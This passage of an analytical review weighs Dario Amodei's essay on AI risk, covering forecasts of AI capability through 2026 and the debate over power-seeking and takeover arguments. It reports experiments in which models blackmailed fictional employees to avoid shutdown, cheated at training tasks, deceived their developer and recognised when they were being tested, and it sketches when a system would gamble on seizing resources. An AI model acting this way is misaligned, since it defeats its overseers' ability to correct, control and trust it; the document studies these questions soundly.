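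| Success rate | Doublings from January 2026 | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 9 | 3 years (early 2029) | 5¼ years (spring 2031) |
| 80% | About 11½ | 3¾ years (late 2029) | 6¾ years (autumn 2032) |

Greenblatt's figure of five years falls between the two results for 80% and corresponds to a doubling about every five months. So he is right that the exponential could continue and still take more than a few years to reach this point.

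The calculation is less of a problem for the forecast of powerful AI, because the definition requires only tasks that take hours, days or weeks. A working month is about 160 hours, or 40 times the horizon in Amodei's footnote. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50% success in 21 months, in the autumn of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that would take until early 2029. The faster trend therefore supports Amodei on this part of the definition, as long as a 50% success rate is good enough.

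The starting point is less certain than the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move each date in the table above by about five months at the faster pace and eight months at the slower one.

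Doubling a task's length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because some past doublings were easy, a forecast that treats them as typical may be too optimistic. Outside that range, difficulty rose with task length roughly as METR assumes, so the finding is not a reason to expect each future doubling to be harder than the last.

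### Progress during 2026

The first new measurements favoured Amodei's forecast. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

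On 20 November, METR's researchers published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding or mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but they cannot as easily train it this way to choose a research direction.

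Mathematics has therefore produced the most striking results. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. That conjecture, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. When Amodei wrote the essay, he could say only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems.

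Progress in ordinary commercial work was also fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It still fell short on most of the projects, but the 2.5% score would have been a poor reason to conclude that AI was decades from doing such work.

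The feedback loop Amodei described also appears to be real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The post *METR Time Horizons* had forecast that AI would double the pace of companies' research only once models reached six-month horizons, in about early 2028. If the growth of horizons has sped up as much as Anthropic's overall progress, each doubling now takes about two and a half months. Nine doublings would then take less than two years, and the year-long horizon would arrive around the end of 2027.

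Some forecasters accordingly moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz had given powerful AI less than a 10% chance in January. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

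These changes of mind are weaker confirmation than they look, because both rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the estimate that changed the forecasts, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Evidence from real work

Companies' records of their own AI use suggest slower progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's measurements gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Google's corresponding figure was about 9 minutes. Going from 12 minutes to a horizon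 of one working year would take more than 13 doublings, so even at four months per doubling, AI would not reach it until 2031.

METR had warned against reading its horizons as a measure of real work. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and it compares the AI with someone new to the project. An experienced employee knows far more about the job, and most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully specified. Naam's figures, by contrast, may understate what AI can do. He discusses the objections that some tasks in the company data may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of its rivals. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible, no system can succeed at 80% of them.

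OpenAI's statements show the same contrast. In September, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detailed measurements, which show that its agents still need close supervision even on shorter tasks. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

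Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. METR found the same kinds of weakness.

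### How much of the definition AI meets

By December 2026 AI had clearly proved unsolved mathematical theorems, one of the definition's examples, but it had not met the broader condition of being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. METR and Epoch found the models weakest at choosing problems worth solving, which is usually part of a laureate's achievement.

The condition about working alone is partly met. AI systems can finish well-specified tasks that would take a person hours or days, but not reliably, and nobody has shown that they can be trusted with weeks of ordinary work. They also fall short of the most capable humans at using a computer, since the best system still fails to match a professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Amodei's definition requires 10 to 100 times human speed, but METR's "several times faster"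 applies only to tasks the AI completes successfully. He expected datacenters large enough to run millions of copies in about 2027.

Powerful AI had not arrived, but the earliest date Amodei gave had not yet passed. Progress during the year made his one-to-two-year forecast more plausible than it looked in January. That progress did not justify the claim that AI "cannot possibly" take more than a few years to surpass people at essentially everything, because the evidence from real work is still consistent with a much later date.

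The jobs forecast will take longer to test, because Amodei first made it in May 2025 and its five years end in 2030. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can do certain freelance projects, but employers may take years to reorganise work around a system that can do them. Amodei wrote that AI "could" displace half of entry-level office jobs, so a healthy job market in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong. But it would count against his reasons for expecting this disruption to be worse than earlier ones, especially if powerful AI had arrived by then.

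## The dispute over "doomerism" and the power-seeking argument

Most of the safety researchers who criticised the essay agreed with Amodei that powerful AI is dangerous. They objected to how he described people who think it is more dangerous than he does. He blames a backlash on the loud voices of 2023 and 2024, whom he doesn't name. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

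In his chapter on autonomy risks, Amodei attributes the view that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power to "many who adopt the doomerism" he described in his introduction. He objects that this view "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. He also thinks the argument rests on a hidden assumption that an AI system must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a purely consequentialist way, choosing every action by its expected results.

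Critics took these passages to be about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned about such systems for about two decades. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The argument as its defenders state it

Amodei presents the power-seeking argument as a prediction about training. Developers train a model on a great variety of tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general. Its defenders do think training could go this way, but they rest their case mainly on what it takes to achieve difficult things:

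1. To do what Amodei expects of powerful AI, such as making scientific breakthroughs, a system has to solve problems that nobody has solved before. It can't do this by repeating what it learned in training. It has to predict where different plans would lead and choose one that works.
2. Whatever the goal, a plan is usually more likely to succeed if it brings in money, computing power and influence, and if it stops anyone from switching the system off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
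3. Developers can't yet choose a system's goals precisely. They reward good behaviour in training, but many different goals would produce the same good behaviour there and very different behaviour once the system had more options.
4. A capable enough system will therefore probably have goals that leave out most of what people care about, and it will have a reason to take power from them. It doesn't need to hate anyone.

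Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, defended the first step in an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. He imagined a war between a general who had only played the role convincingly in films and one who had won real battles by choosing whatever would achieve the result he wanted. Stewart thought the second would obviously win, and doubted that a country of geniuses could consist of actors. The report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes a similar case about AI that could carry out research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such research would involve many new and varied obstacles, and the report concludes that AI able to overcome them would likely pursue unwanted goals, even if developers took significant countermeasures.

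On the second step, Yudkowsky has argued that the danger lies in the world and not in any particular AI. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, any system that searches well enough for ways to get paperclips will find that one. In support of the third step, he has argued that training corrects a model's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to pass all the tests.

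These are arguments that catastrophe is likely. Stewart told Shapira that he put the chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone at 60% to 90%, and above 90% if someone built it with current techniques. Most of his optimism came from the possibility that nobody would build it that way. It frustrated him to hear people say his side thought doom was inevitable, because if he believed that, he would relax and do something else.

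Amodei's definition of doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable doesn't fit the people at MIRI. His later description comes closer, because the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does present disaster as practically certain once someone builds the technology, and Amodei is entitled to answer that claim.

### Paperclips and staples

The standard illustration of the power-seeking argument is an AI system that wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole world, including its people, into paperclips. Amodei's phrase about a "single, coherent, narrow goal" seems to refer to it. Yudkowsky replied that he and his colleagues had used one goal because it was easier to explain. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he wrote, arguing that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would treat people the same way.

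To illustrate his point, suppose a system values only paperclips, each of which takes a gram of steel. Its score is the square root of the number of paperclips, so each additional one matters a little less to it than the last. With 500 grams of steel it scores about 22, and with 2,000 grams about 45.

Now suppose it also values staples, which take a gram each, and gives them twice the weight. Its score is √p + 2√s, where p is the number of paperclips and s the number of staples. It does best by making four staples for every paperclip. With 500 grams, it makes 100 paperclips and 400 staples and scores 10 + 40 = 50. With 2,000 grams, it makes 400 paperclips and 1,600 staples and scores 20 + 80 = 100.

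In both cases, four times as much steel doubles the score. This is true for any number of terms of this kind. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the best possible score with R grams is √(R × (w₁² + w₂² + …)). Adding goals changes what the system makes, but it still gains from more steel. Yudkowsky is therefore right on this point, and the essay's remark about a single goal doesn't weaken the argument.

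One reader who debated the essay online still thought it wrong to accuse Amodei of a strawman. The reader argued that an AI system with a hundred simple goals might quickly satisfy most of them and then spend nearly all its resources on the hardest one, so its behaviour would look monomaniacal after all. In this reader's view, Amodei's mistake was to call such monomania a hidden assumption, when Yudkowsky's side openly argues for it as a conclusion.

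The calculation doesn't show that the system would seize power, because it assumes that trying to get more steel carries no risk. Suppose the system with 500 grams could try to take five tonnes, which would raise its score from 50 to 5,000, but people would shut it down if it failed, leaving it with a score of zero. The attempt would be worth making if the chance of success were above 1%. If the system's score could never go above 60, it would have little left to gain, and the chance of success would have to be above 83%.

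The power-seeking argument therefore needs several further premises. The system's goals must be hard to satisfy, it must have a reasonable chance of getting away with taking power, and its goals must not include leaving people in charge. It must also be the kind of system that acts on such calculations. Mowshowitz thinks these conditions are easy to meet. He argues that power helps with any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and is especially useful to someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. He thinks even a system guided by virtues, or by most kinds of moral rule, would conclude that it should become more powerful. That last claim is doubtful, since many moral traditions treat refusing power as a virtue, and a developer could train a system on those.

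Yudkowsky wrote that his case depends only on the premise that the system's goals don't include a future full of people, or other beings, who enjoy their lives and care about one another. He compared the chance of such a goal turning up among the others to the chance of monkeys typing Shakespeare, which is about zero whether there is one monkey or a hundred. He accepted that training on human writing makes humane values much more likely, but thought the chance would still be negligible.

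The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Monkeys typing at random don't produce even a page of Shakespeare, but AI models trained on human writing can explain ordinary morality and follow it in most of their conversations. Nobody knows whether they would still follow it if they became able to take whatever they wanted. But a training process that gets this far isn't much like random typing, so one can't simply assume it has no chance of going further.

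### Amodei's case from personality

Amodei's better objection is about what training produces. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of human writing, from which it learns a wide range of human motives and characters, or "personas". He thinks later training mostly selects one or more of these personas rather than giving the model a completely new goal. Later training can also teach the model methods, so that it doesn't have to derive them all from its goal. A model that has learned to be a conscientious programmer may then write software conscientiously without ever working out what would maximise the chance of the software existing.

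The experiment in which Claude cheated and came to see itself as a "bad person" is good evidence for this. A system that cared only about scoring well on its tasks would have had no reason to become destructive in unrelated ways, or to behave differently depending on whether the researchers had forbidden cheating or asked for it. Yet asking Claude to cheat, instead of forbidding it, prevented the wider damage, which suggests that the model's idea of its own character influenced what it did. The experiment gives less reassurance that developers can easily keep that character good.

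Amodei still thinks AI could be dangerous, but he replaces the power-seeking argument with what he calls a "more moderate and more robust" one, that some of the odd behaviour training produces will be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or believe that it is playing a video game in which it has to kill everyone else. It might develop a personality that people would call paranoid or violent, or seek power simply because it has the character of someone who enjoys it.

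One reader mocked these examples as the fear that an AI system will watch *Terminator* and decide to copy it, and another thought they were conveniently the kind of problem that Anthropic was already set up to catch. The first complaint is unfair, because Amodei offered the examples only as illustrations. Mowshowitz considered the moderate argument correct but "extremely modest and obvious", since it claims only that AI could get out of control. In his view, some copies of a model would inevitably become misaligned by default, and misalignment would make some of those better at surviving or spreading.

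An advantage of the moderate argument, which its critics rarely mentioned, is that it doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. It would still hold if Yudkowsky turned out to be wrong about how advanced AI systems choose their plans, so readers who reject the power-seeking argument still have a reason to worry about AI takeover.

### Understanding an argument without acting on it

One defender of Amodei in the online debate developed his position further than he had, by distinguishing between systems that reason backwards from a result and systems whose training has given them certain habits of work. A programming system of the first kind would look for the actions that maximise the probability that the software gets written, and would find that taking over the world is one of them. A system of the second kind might follow the same reasoning, judge it valid and carry on writing code, because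 nobody had trained it to maximise that probability. People can react the same way to a clever argument for doing something outrageous.

The defender thought that people use both kinds of thinking. Landing on the Moon required reasoning backwards from the goal, but in established fields experts mostly see the right move at once, while beginners typically work everything out from its consequences. Current language models seemed to run mainly on trained habits, and the defender knew of no strong reason why developers couldn't keep them that way. The defender added that this argument was too weak to justify building human-level AI.

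Shapira answered by comparing an AI system to a car. The system's personality is the driver, and its ability to work out which actions lead to which results is the engine. Companies keep making the engine more powerful, and a pleasant driver doesn't make it less so. He thought the engine had to exist separately from the personality, because a system that predicts what a ruthless opponent will do needs to be able to reason like one. With a small change to the code, someone could then replace the driver. Stewart pointed out that users already talk models out of their trained personas.

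Shapira also worried that even a friendly system might be asked to write a new AI program and leave its own friendliness out of it. Stewart was less sure, because he expected a sufficiently capable system to avoid creating a successor that conflicted with its values. For him, the question was what those values really were.

The car analogy helps explain the risk from people who misuse or modify a model, but it's less convincing as a description of how a neural network works. In the cheating experiment, training Claude on one kind of task changed how it behaved in others, which suggests that the engine and the driver aren't fully separate. But users can easily get around a persona, which supports Shapira's view. Models may be partly separable in this way, and experiments are needed to find out how far.

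### Whether competition favours systems that seek power

Other critics accepted that a developer might build a capable system that didn't seek power, but argued that this wouldn't help for long. One wrote that somebody else could then build a strictly more powerful system that did seek power, probably with much less effort. If the two competed for customers, computing power or military advantage, the one that put everything into winning would tend to win, so on this view it hardly matters how pleasant the latest version of Claude is.

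Amodei's defender replied that this is a different argument, because it depends on people being reckless enough to build the second system, while Amodei was discussing whether training by itself produces power-seeking. That is a fair reading of the chapter, but anyone forecasting what will happen has to consider both arguments. Amodei says that the commercial race will make it harder for companies to focus on autonomy risks, and that he worries most about the least responsible developers.

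Nobody has proved that competition always produces this result, as one critic who believed it did admitted, and he thought Amodei was "not unreasonable" to want a proof. Another participant suggested that the outcome depends on how long a system waits for feedback on whether its actions worked. A language model learning to predict text gets feedback after every word, which rewards imitation. A system that has to take thousands of steps before getting feedback is under more pressure to plan and to gather whatever might be useful later. If so, power-seeking isn't inevitable, and developers can influence it through their choice of training tasks. But companies want AI that can work alone for days or weeks, so commercial pressure is pushing them towards training that would encourage power-seeking.

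Greenblatt, who estimates the chance of misaligned AI takeover at around 40%, expects AI systems to speed up AI research so much that developers may soon have systems far beyond human ability. Those systems would be more likely than today's to be extremely good at pursuing long-range goals, and they might work quite differently. People would struggle to supervise them because they couldn't follow what the systems were doing. Mowshowitz thinks that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations and will disappear as the limitations do, as he believes it does when people become really good at something. If either is right, Amodei's evidence about personas is sound for current models but may not hold for later ones.

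### What evidence would separate the two views

The two sides agree that models have deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, says nobody has shown whether models can develop a stable objective that makes undermining human control a lasting aim, or whether they only do such things as a strategy in particular situations. A model that blackmails someone to finish an assigned task may not seek power once the task is over.

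If the defenders of the power-seeking argument are right, attempts to gain power should become more common as systems grow more capable and train on longer tasks, even if developers work just as hard on the models' character. The attempts should also look alike across models with different personalities, and return after developers have trained them away. If Amodei is right, misbehaviour should remain varied and somewhat bizarre. It should depend on how a model sees itself, and changes like the new instruction about cheating should continue to fix it. Interpretability could also help settle the dispute if researchers could use it to tell whether a well-behaved model has no interest in power or is only waiting for a better opportunity.

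Good behaviour from today's models is only weak evidence for one view over the other, because a system that would certainly lose a fight for control has nothing to gain by starting one, whatever its goals. One critic of the essay wrote that the power-seeking argument made few useful predictions about current models because those models weren't very powerful. This may be true, but it also makes the theory hardest to test while testing is still safe. Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise complained that it relied on parables and offered nothing that data could refute.

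Stewart rejected the idea that instrumental convergence is purely theoretical. He told Shapira that people can observe it throughout nature, in games and in human society, where almost everyone finds money and influence useful. These examples are good evidence for the second step of the argument, that power is useful, but weaker evidence for the rest, because many people who could pursue power more ruthlessly choose not to.

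Amodei asks for stronger evidence before governments take stronger action, which Stewart called reversing the burden of proof. But he doesn't say which observations would persuade him that the pessimists were right. Shapira thought an empirically minded person should have listed them. As an example of what happens without a firm commitment, he recalled that Sam Altman once said it might be time to slow down if new models began to surprise their makers, but later wrote that he enjoyed finding out what each new model could do. A list from Amodei would have let readers test his claim to be guided by evidence. They could fairly ask Yudkowsky's side for one too.

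### The complaint about labels

Several critics objected to the word "doomerism" at least as much as to the argument. Greenblatt agreed that some people who think the risk is very high are sensationalist and unreasonable, but he thought Amodei had confused these people with the view itself, which Greenblatt considers reasonable. He noted that some people who think the risk is low are sensationalist too, and that Amodei wouldn't want to be judged by them. He wished Amodei had responded to the members of Anthropic's own alignment science team who were more worried than Amodei was.

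Those colleagues are a problem for Amodei's remark about people who don't build AI systems every day. Evan Hubinger's public warning also showed that experience of building AI doesn't make everyone sceptical of high estimates. Stewart also doubted that Amodei had any private knowledge that disproved instrumental convergence, and said Amodei should share it if he did.

Mowshowitz called the term "quasi-religious" an attack on people's status that let Amodei avoid addressing their reasoning. He found it hypocritical coming from the head of a company named Anthropic, in an essay that opens with a scene from a science fiction film. He argued that any accurate description of powerful AI will sound like science fiction. He also disputed Amodei's account of the backlash, blaming it mainly on a coordinated effort by economic interests and on people concluding that the warnings were overblown because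 nothing terrible had happened yet. He accepted that worried people had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and some proposed laws that would have covered models too small to matter.

Rob Bensinger, who also works in communications at MIRI but was giving his own views, wrote that the essay opens with "a tirade full of strawmen" of what seemed to be Yudkowsky and Soares's position. He argued that readers couldn't check the description against the original because Amodei didn't name MIRI. Stewart made the same complaint, adding that nobody could defend themselves against criticism of unnamed people. Shapira thought Amodei had no excuse for getting the argument wrong, since he had discussed it in detail with Yudkowsky and others from MIRI in 2014.

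Amodei's critics sometimes overlooked his caveats. He wrote that many people had thought about AI risk in an "analytic and sober way" for years, and in a footnote he extended his criticism of doomerism to people who prophesy salvation through AI. On its own, the introduction attacks a style of talking, which Greenblatt agrees exists. But the later chapter attributes the power-seeking argument to followers of doomerism. A newcomer could easily conclude that only cranks believe the argument, and wouldn't learn from the essay where to find its best version.

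The critics also disputed Amodei's claim that the belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling. Stewart answered that this would make sense if people were saying nothing could be done, but his side wants people to stop building the technology. Bensinger thought Amodei's own pessimism about an agreement with China was a better example of a self-fulfilling belief.

### Whether artificial tests prove anything

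A narrower objection concerns Amodei's reply to critics who call experiments on misbehaving models artificial. He argues that ordinary training may contain similar traps, but one of those critics pointed out that this answers a different complaint. The criticism was mainly about *Agentic Misalignment*, the Anthropic study in which models blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. The study tested how models that had already finished training might behave at work inside a company. In the abstract presented by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the researchers recommend caution about giving current models sensitive information with little human oversight, and report that they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Whether the situation could occur in a real company matters a great deal for a study of this kind, and unrealistic situations in training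 are a separate danger.

Amodei's defence works for the experiment on cheating, which was about what training does to a model. Another reader suggested that he had meant to defend all such experiments, including the one in which Claude deceived Anthropic after seeing evidence that the company was evil. If so, he treated one defence as enough for studies with different purposes.

The same critic found a second problem a few paragraphs later, where Amodei warns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested. The blackmail scenario was one of the tests it recognized. When researchers examined the model's internal activity as it read the scenario, they found activity in features associated with fictional and suspicious content. The critic argued that Amodei couldn't dismiss the test's artificiality as irrelevant and also treat the model's recognition of that artificiality as important.

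In one version of the study, the researchers told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. According to MATS, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. This result is evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that models blackmail people only because they know the story is made up. It isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour.

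Amodei could also have argued that every test will look artificial to a sufficiently intelligent system, so debating the realism of any one test is futile. That would have fit his warning about Sonnet 4.5, but it would have made the experiments weaker evidence for his own moderate argument, where he uses them to show that models already misbehave in strange and varied ways.

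## The charge that the essay was not alarmed enough

Many of the same critics thought Amodei's tone and his requests to governments were too mild for the danger he described. Mowshowitz took Amodei's central message to be that AI might kill everyone, but that people shouldn't take this too seriously, say it too plainly or ask for too much. Amodei believed that machines able to take over the world could be one or two years away. The main law he wanted for the companies building them would require them to disclose their safety practices.

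### What the term "autonomy risks" leaves out

Greenblatt wanted Amodei to spell out what "autonomy risks" and "destroying humanity" mean. In his view, a violent takeover that kills most people is one of the central ways things could go badly, and any survivors would lose control over the future. He wrote that a substantial chance of this "should be jarring", but that someone skimming the essay might not realise it was at stake. Mowshowitz thought "autonomy risks" sounded too civilised and gave people who would rather not listen an easy way not to.

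Amodei mentions exterminating humanity three times in his chapter on autonomy risks, but all in one paragraph, in examples such as a model that believes it is playing a video game. A skimming reader is more likely to see the list of five risks near the beginning, where he asks whether the country of geniuses could "militarily dominate the world" and doesn't mention anyone dying. He is blunter about terrorism, writing that if AI makes it easy to kill millions of people, sooner or later someone will do it.

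The early news coverage supports Greenblatt. Of the seven reports in the table on press coverage, only three plainly mentioned an AI takeover, and Gizmodo's mentioned it only under Amodei's own label. Even an attentive reader could misjudge Amodei's estimate of the risk. Shapira, who asks every guest on his podcast for their probability of doom, thought it odd that Amodei hadn't allowed even "a couple percent" for it. He later said Amodei's estimate was below 2%, while admitting that he was putting words in his mouth. Amodei had publicly put it at 25% four months before the essay appeared.

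Shapira's main complaint was the essay's "missing mood". He thought someone who expected superintelligence within a few years should sound terrified of getting it wrong. Stewart agreed, and said Amodei should have made it clearer that "the house is on fire". The criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei writes that he wants to "jolt people awake" and that the coming years will be "impossibly hard". But he is much calmer in the chapter on autonomy risks, which he ends by saying that he is optimistic overall. He closes the essay by saying that humanity has a way of finding the strength to prevail at what seems like the last minute, which Mowshowitz compared to how things worked out for the bumbling film detective Inspector Clouseau.

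### Stopping at a country of geniuses

Greenblatt and Mowshowitz also thought Amodei understated the danger by considering only modest gains in AI ability. Mowshowitz expected a country of geniuses to start improving itself immediately, and to solve robotics and invent other technologies soon afterwards. He therefore thought it was mostly a mistake to ask what it would do over several years if its abilities stayed constant, because by then people would already have passed the point of no return.

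One reader found it suspicious that the threat was exactly the right size for a good film plot, and asked why humanity should confront 50 million geniuses and not 50 trillion "supergeniuses" in the asteroid belt, thinking 10,000 times as fast as people. Another answered that something like the smaller scenario would come before the larger one, and that if people can't deal with a country of geniuses, it makes no difference whether they could have dealt with what came next.

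That is a good reason to start with the country of geniuses, but not to leave out more capable systems. Amodei uses the prospect of AI building its own successors to argue that powerful AI is close and that an autocracy must not get it first. But he says little about whether the training methods he recommends would still work on systems far beyond human ability, which is Greenblatt's main worry.

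### Whether Anthropic "has this covered"

Amodei wants democracies to use part of the lead from export controls to build AI more carefully. Greenblatt read him as strongly implying that Anthropic "has this covered", meaning that if Anthropic led the field and had a small buffer to use for caution, it wouldn't be imposing an unreasonable amount of risk on everyone else.

Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at around 40%. He thought it would still be about 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considered an optimistic case for the company. He thought a lead of two or three years, used well for safety, would substantially lower the risk, but he didn't expect that to happen. As he understood it, the companies' main hope was that AI systems would automate safety research, so that safety methods would improve as quickly as the systems. He thought this could work but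 might easily fail.

Someone replying to Greenblatt read the essay differently. Amodei writes that "the only solution is legislation", which implies that the danger would be serious even if the leading company behaved responsibly. But the commenter conceded that the laws Amodei describes would mainly bring the least responsible companies up to Anthropic's standard and keep competition from lowering it. This suggests that Anthropic's present effort would be about enough for its own models, which the commenter thought was very plausibly false.

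Greenblatt's reading goes somewhat further than the text. Amodei warns that Claude's training might fail in new situations and that "it's important to be paranoid" when humanity is at risk, but he doesn't say how much danger would remain if every developer behaved like Anthropic. Greenblatt guessed that many of the company's safety staff didn't believe it had the problem covered. This was true of at least one senior member, Hubinger, who admitted in September that there was no plan yet for superintelligence. However, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quoted him as believing that the company was trying its best.

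At a summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", or probability of doom. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. He had used the 25% figure before.

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
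| Stewart | 60% to 90% | Superintelligent AI killing everyone |
| Greenblatt | About 40% | Misaligned AI takeover |
| Greenblatt | Perhaps 20% | Misaligned AI takeover if Anthropic had a three-month lead |
| Amodei (September 2025) | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

These estimates cover different events. Greenblatt counts a takeover as any case in which AI systems illegitimately gain most of the world's power, even if they do it by capturing governments without open violence and many people survive. Amodei's phrase could also cover a dictatorship that uses obedient AI, so his estimate for AI takeover alone may be well below 25%.

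Amodei's 25% is compatible with his statement in the essay that "our odds are good" if people act "decisively and carefully", since most people would call a 75% chance good odds. But a reader who sees only that statement can't tell whether he means 75% or 99%. In the chapter on autonomy risks, he gives only "a measurable probability". Someone deciding how strict a law to support needs to know whether the risk is one in four or one in a thousand.

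### Who has to prove what

Stewart saw the essay as another example of a messaging strategy he thought the AI industry had used for two years. He listed four habits. Companies caricature critics without naming them. They dismiss arguments as too theoretical and define empirical evidence so narrowly that the only way to get any is to push ahead and see what happens. They demand definitive proof that their project will destroy the world, when they should have to show that it won't. And they predict superhuman AI within years while suggesting that this leaves enough time to make it safe by trial and error.

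He told Shapira that on the most cynical interpretation, the industry was copying tobacco companies, which knew about the risk of lung cancer but stressed uncertainty to delay a response. He also thought Amodei might be sincere and have talked himself into views that suited his company. The comparison fits the request for more evidence but little else, because tobacco companies denied the harm their product caused, while Amodei is trying to publicise the risks of AI.

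Stewart also accused Amodei of reversing Anthropic's earlier position. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company should "always act under the assumption" that it might be in a pessimistic scenario, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the 2026 essay, Amodei writes that much more significant action will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

The 2023 statement comes from a discussion of what Anthropic should do in three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a great deal of work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and "sound the alarm". If the situation were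 nearly that bad, the company thought redirecting collective effort towards safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime might help.

Amodei's demand for stronger evidence applies to government action. He is more cautious about laws than about a company's own precautions because laws also bind people who doubt the risk. The two texts don't directly contradict each other, since a company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants the law to impose on everyone.

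The distinction is less convincing because, while a law may force costs on unwilling companies, a company that builds dangerous AI also endangers people who never agreed to it. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September partly for this reason. According to Stanciuc, he argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone to develop such technology.

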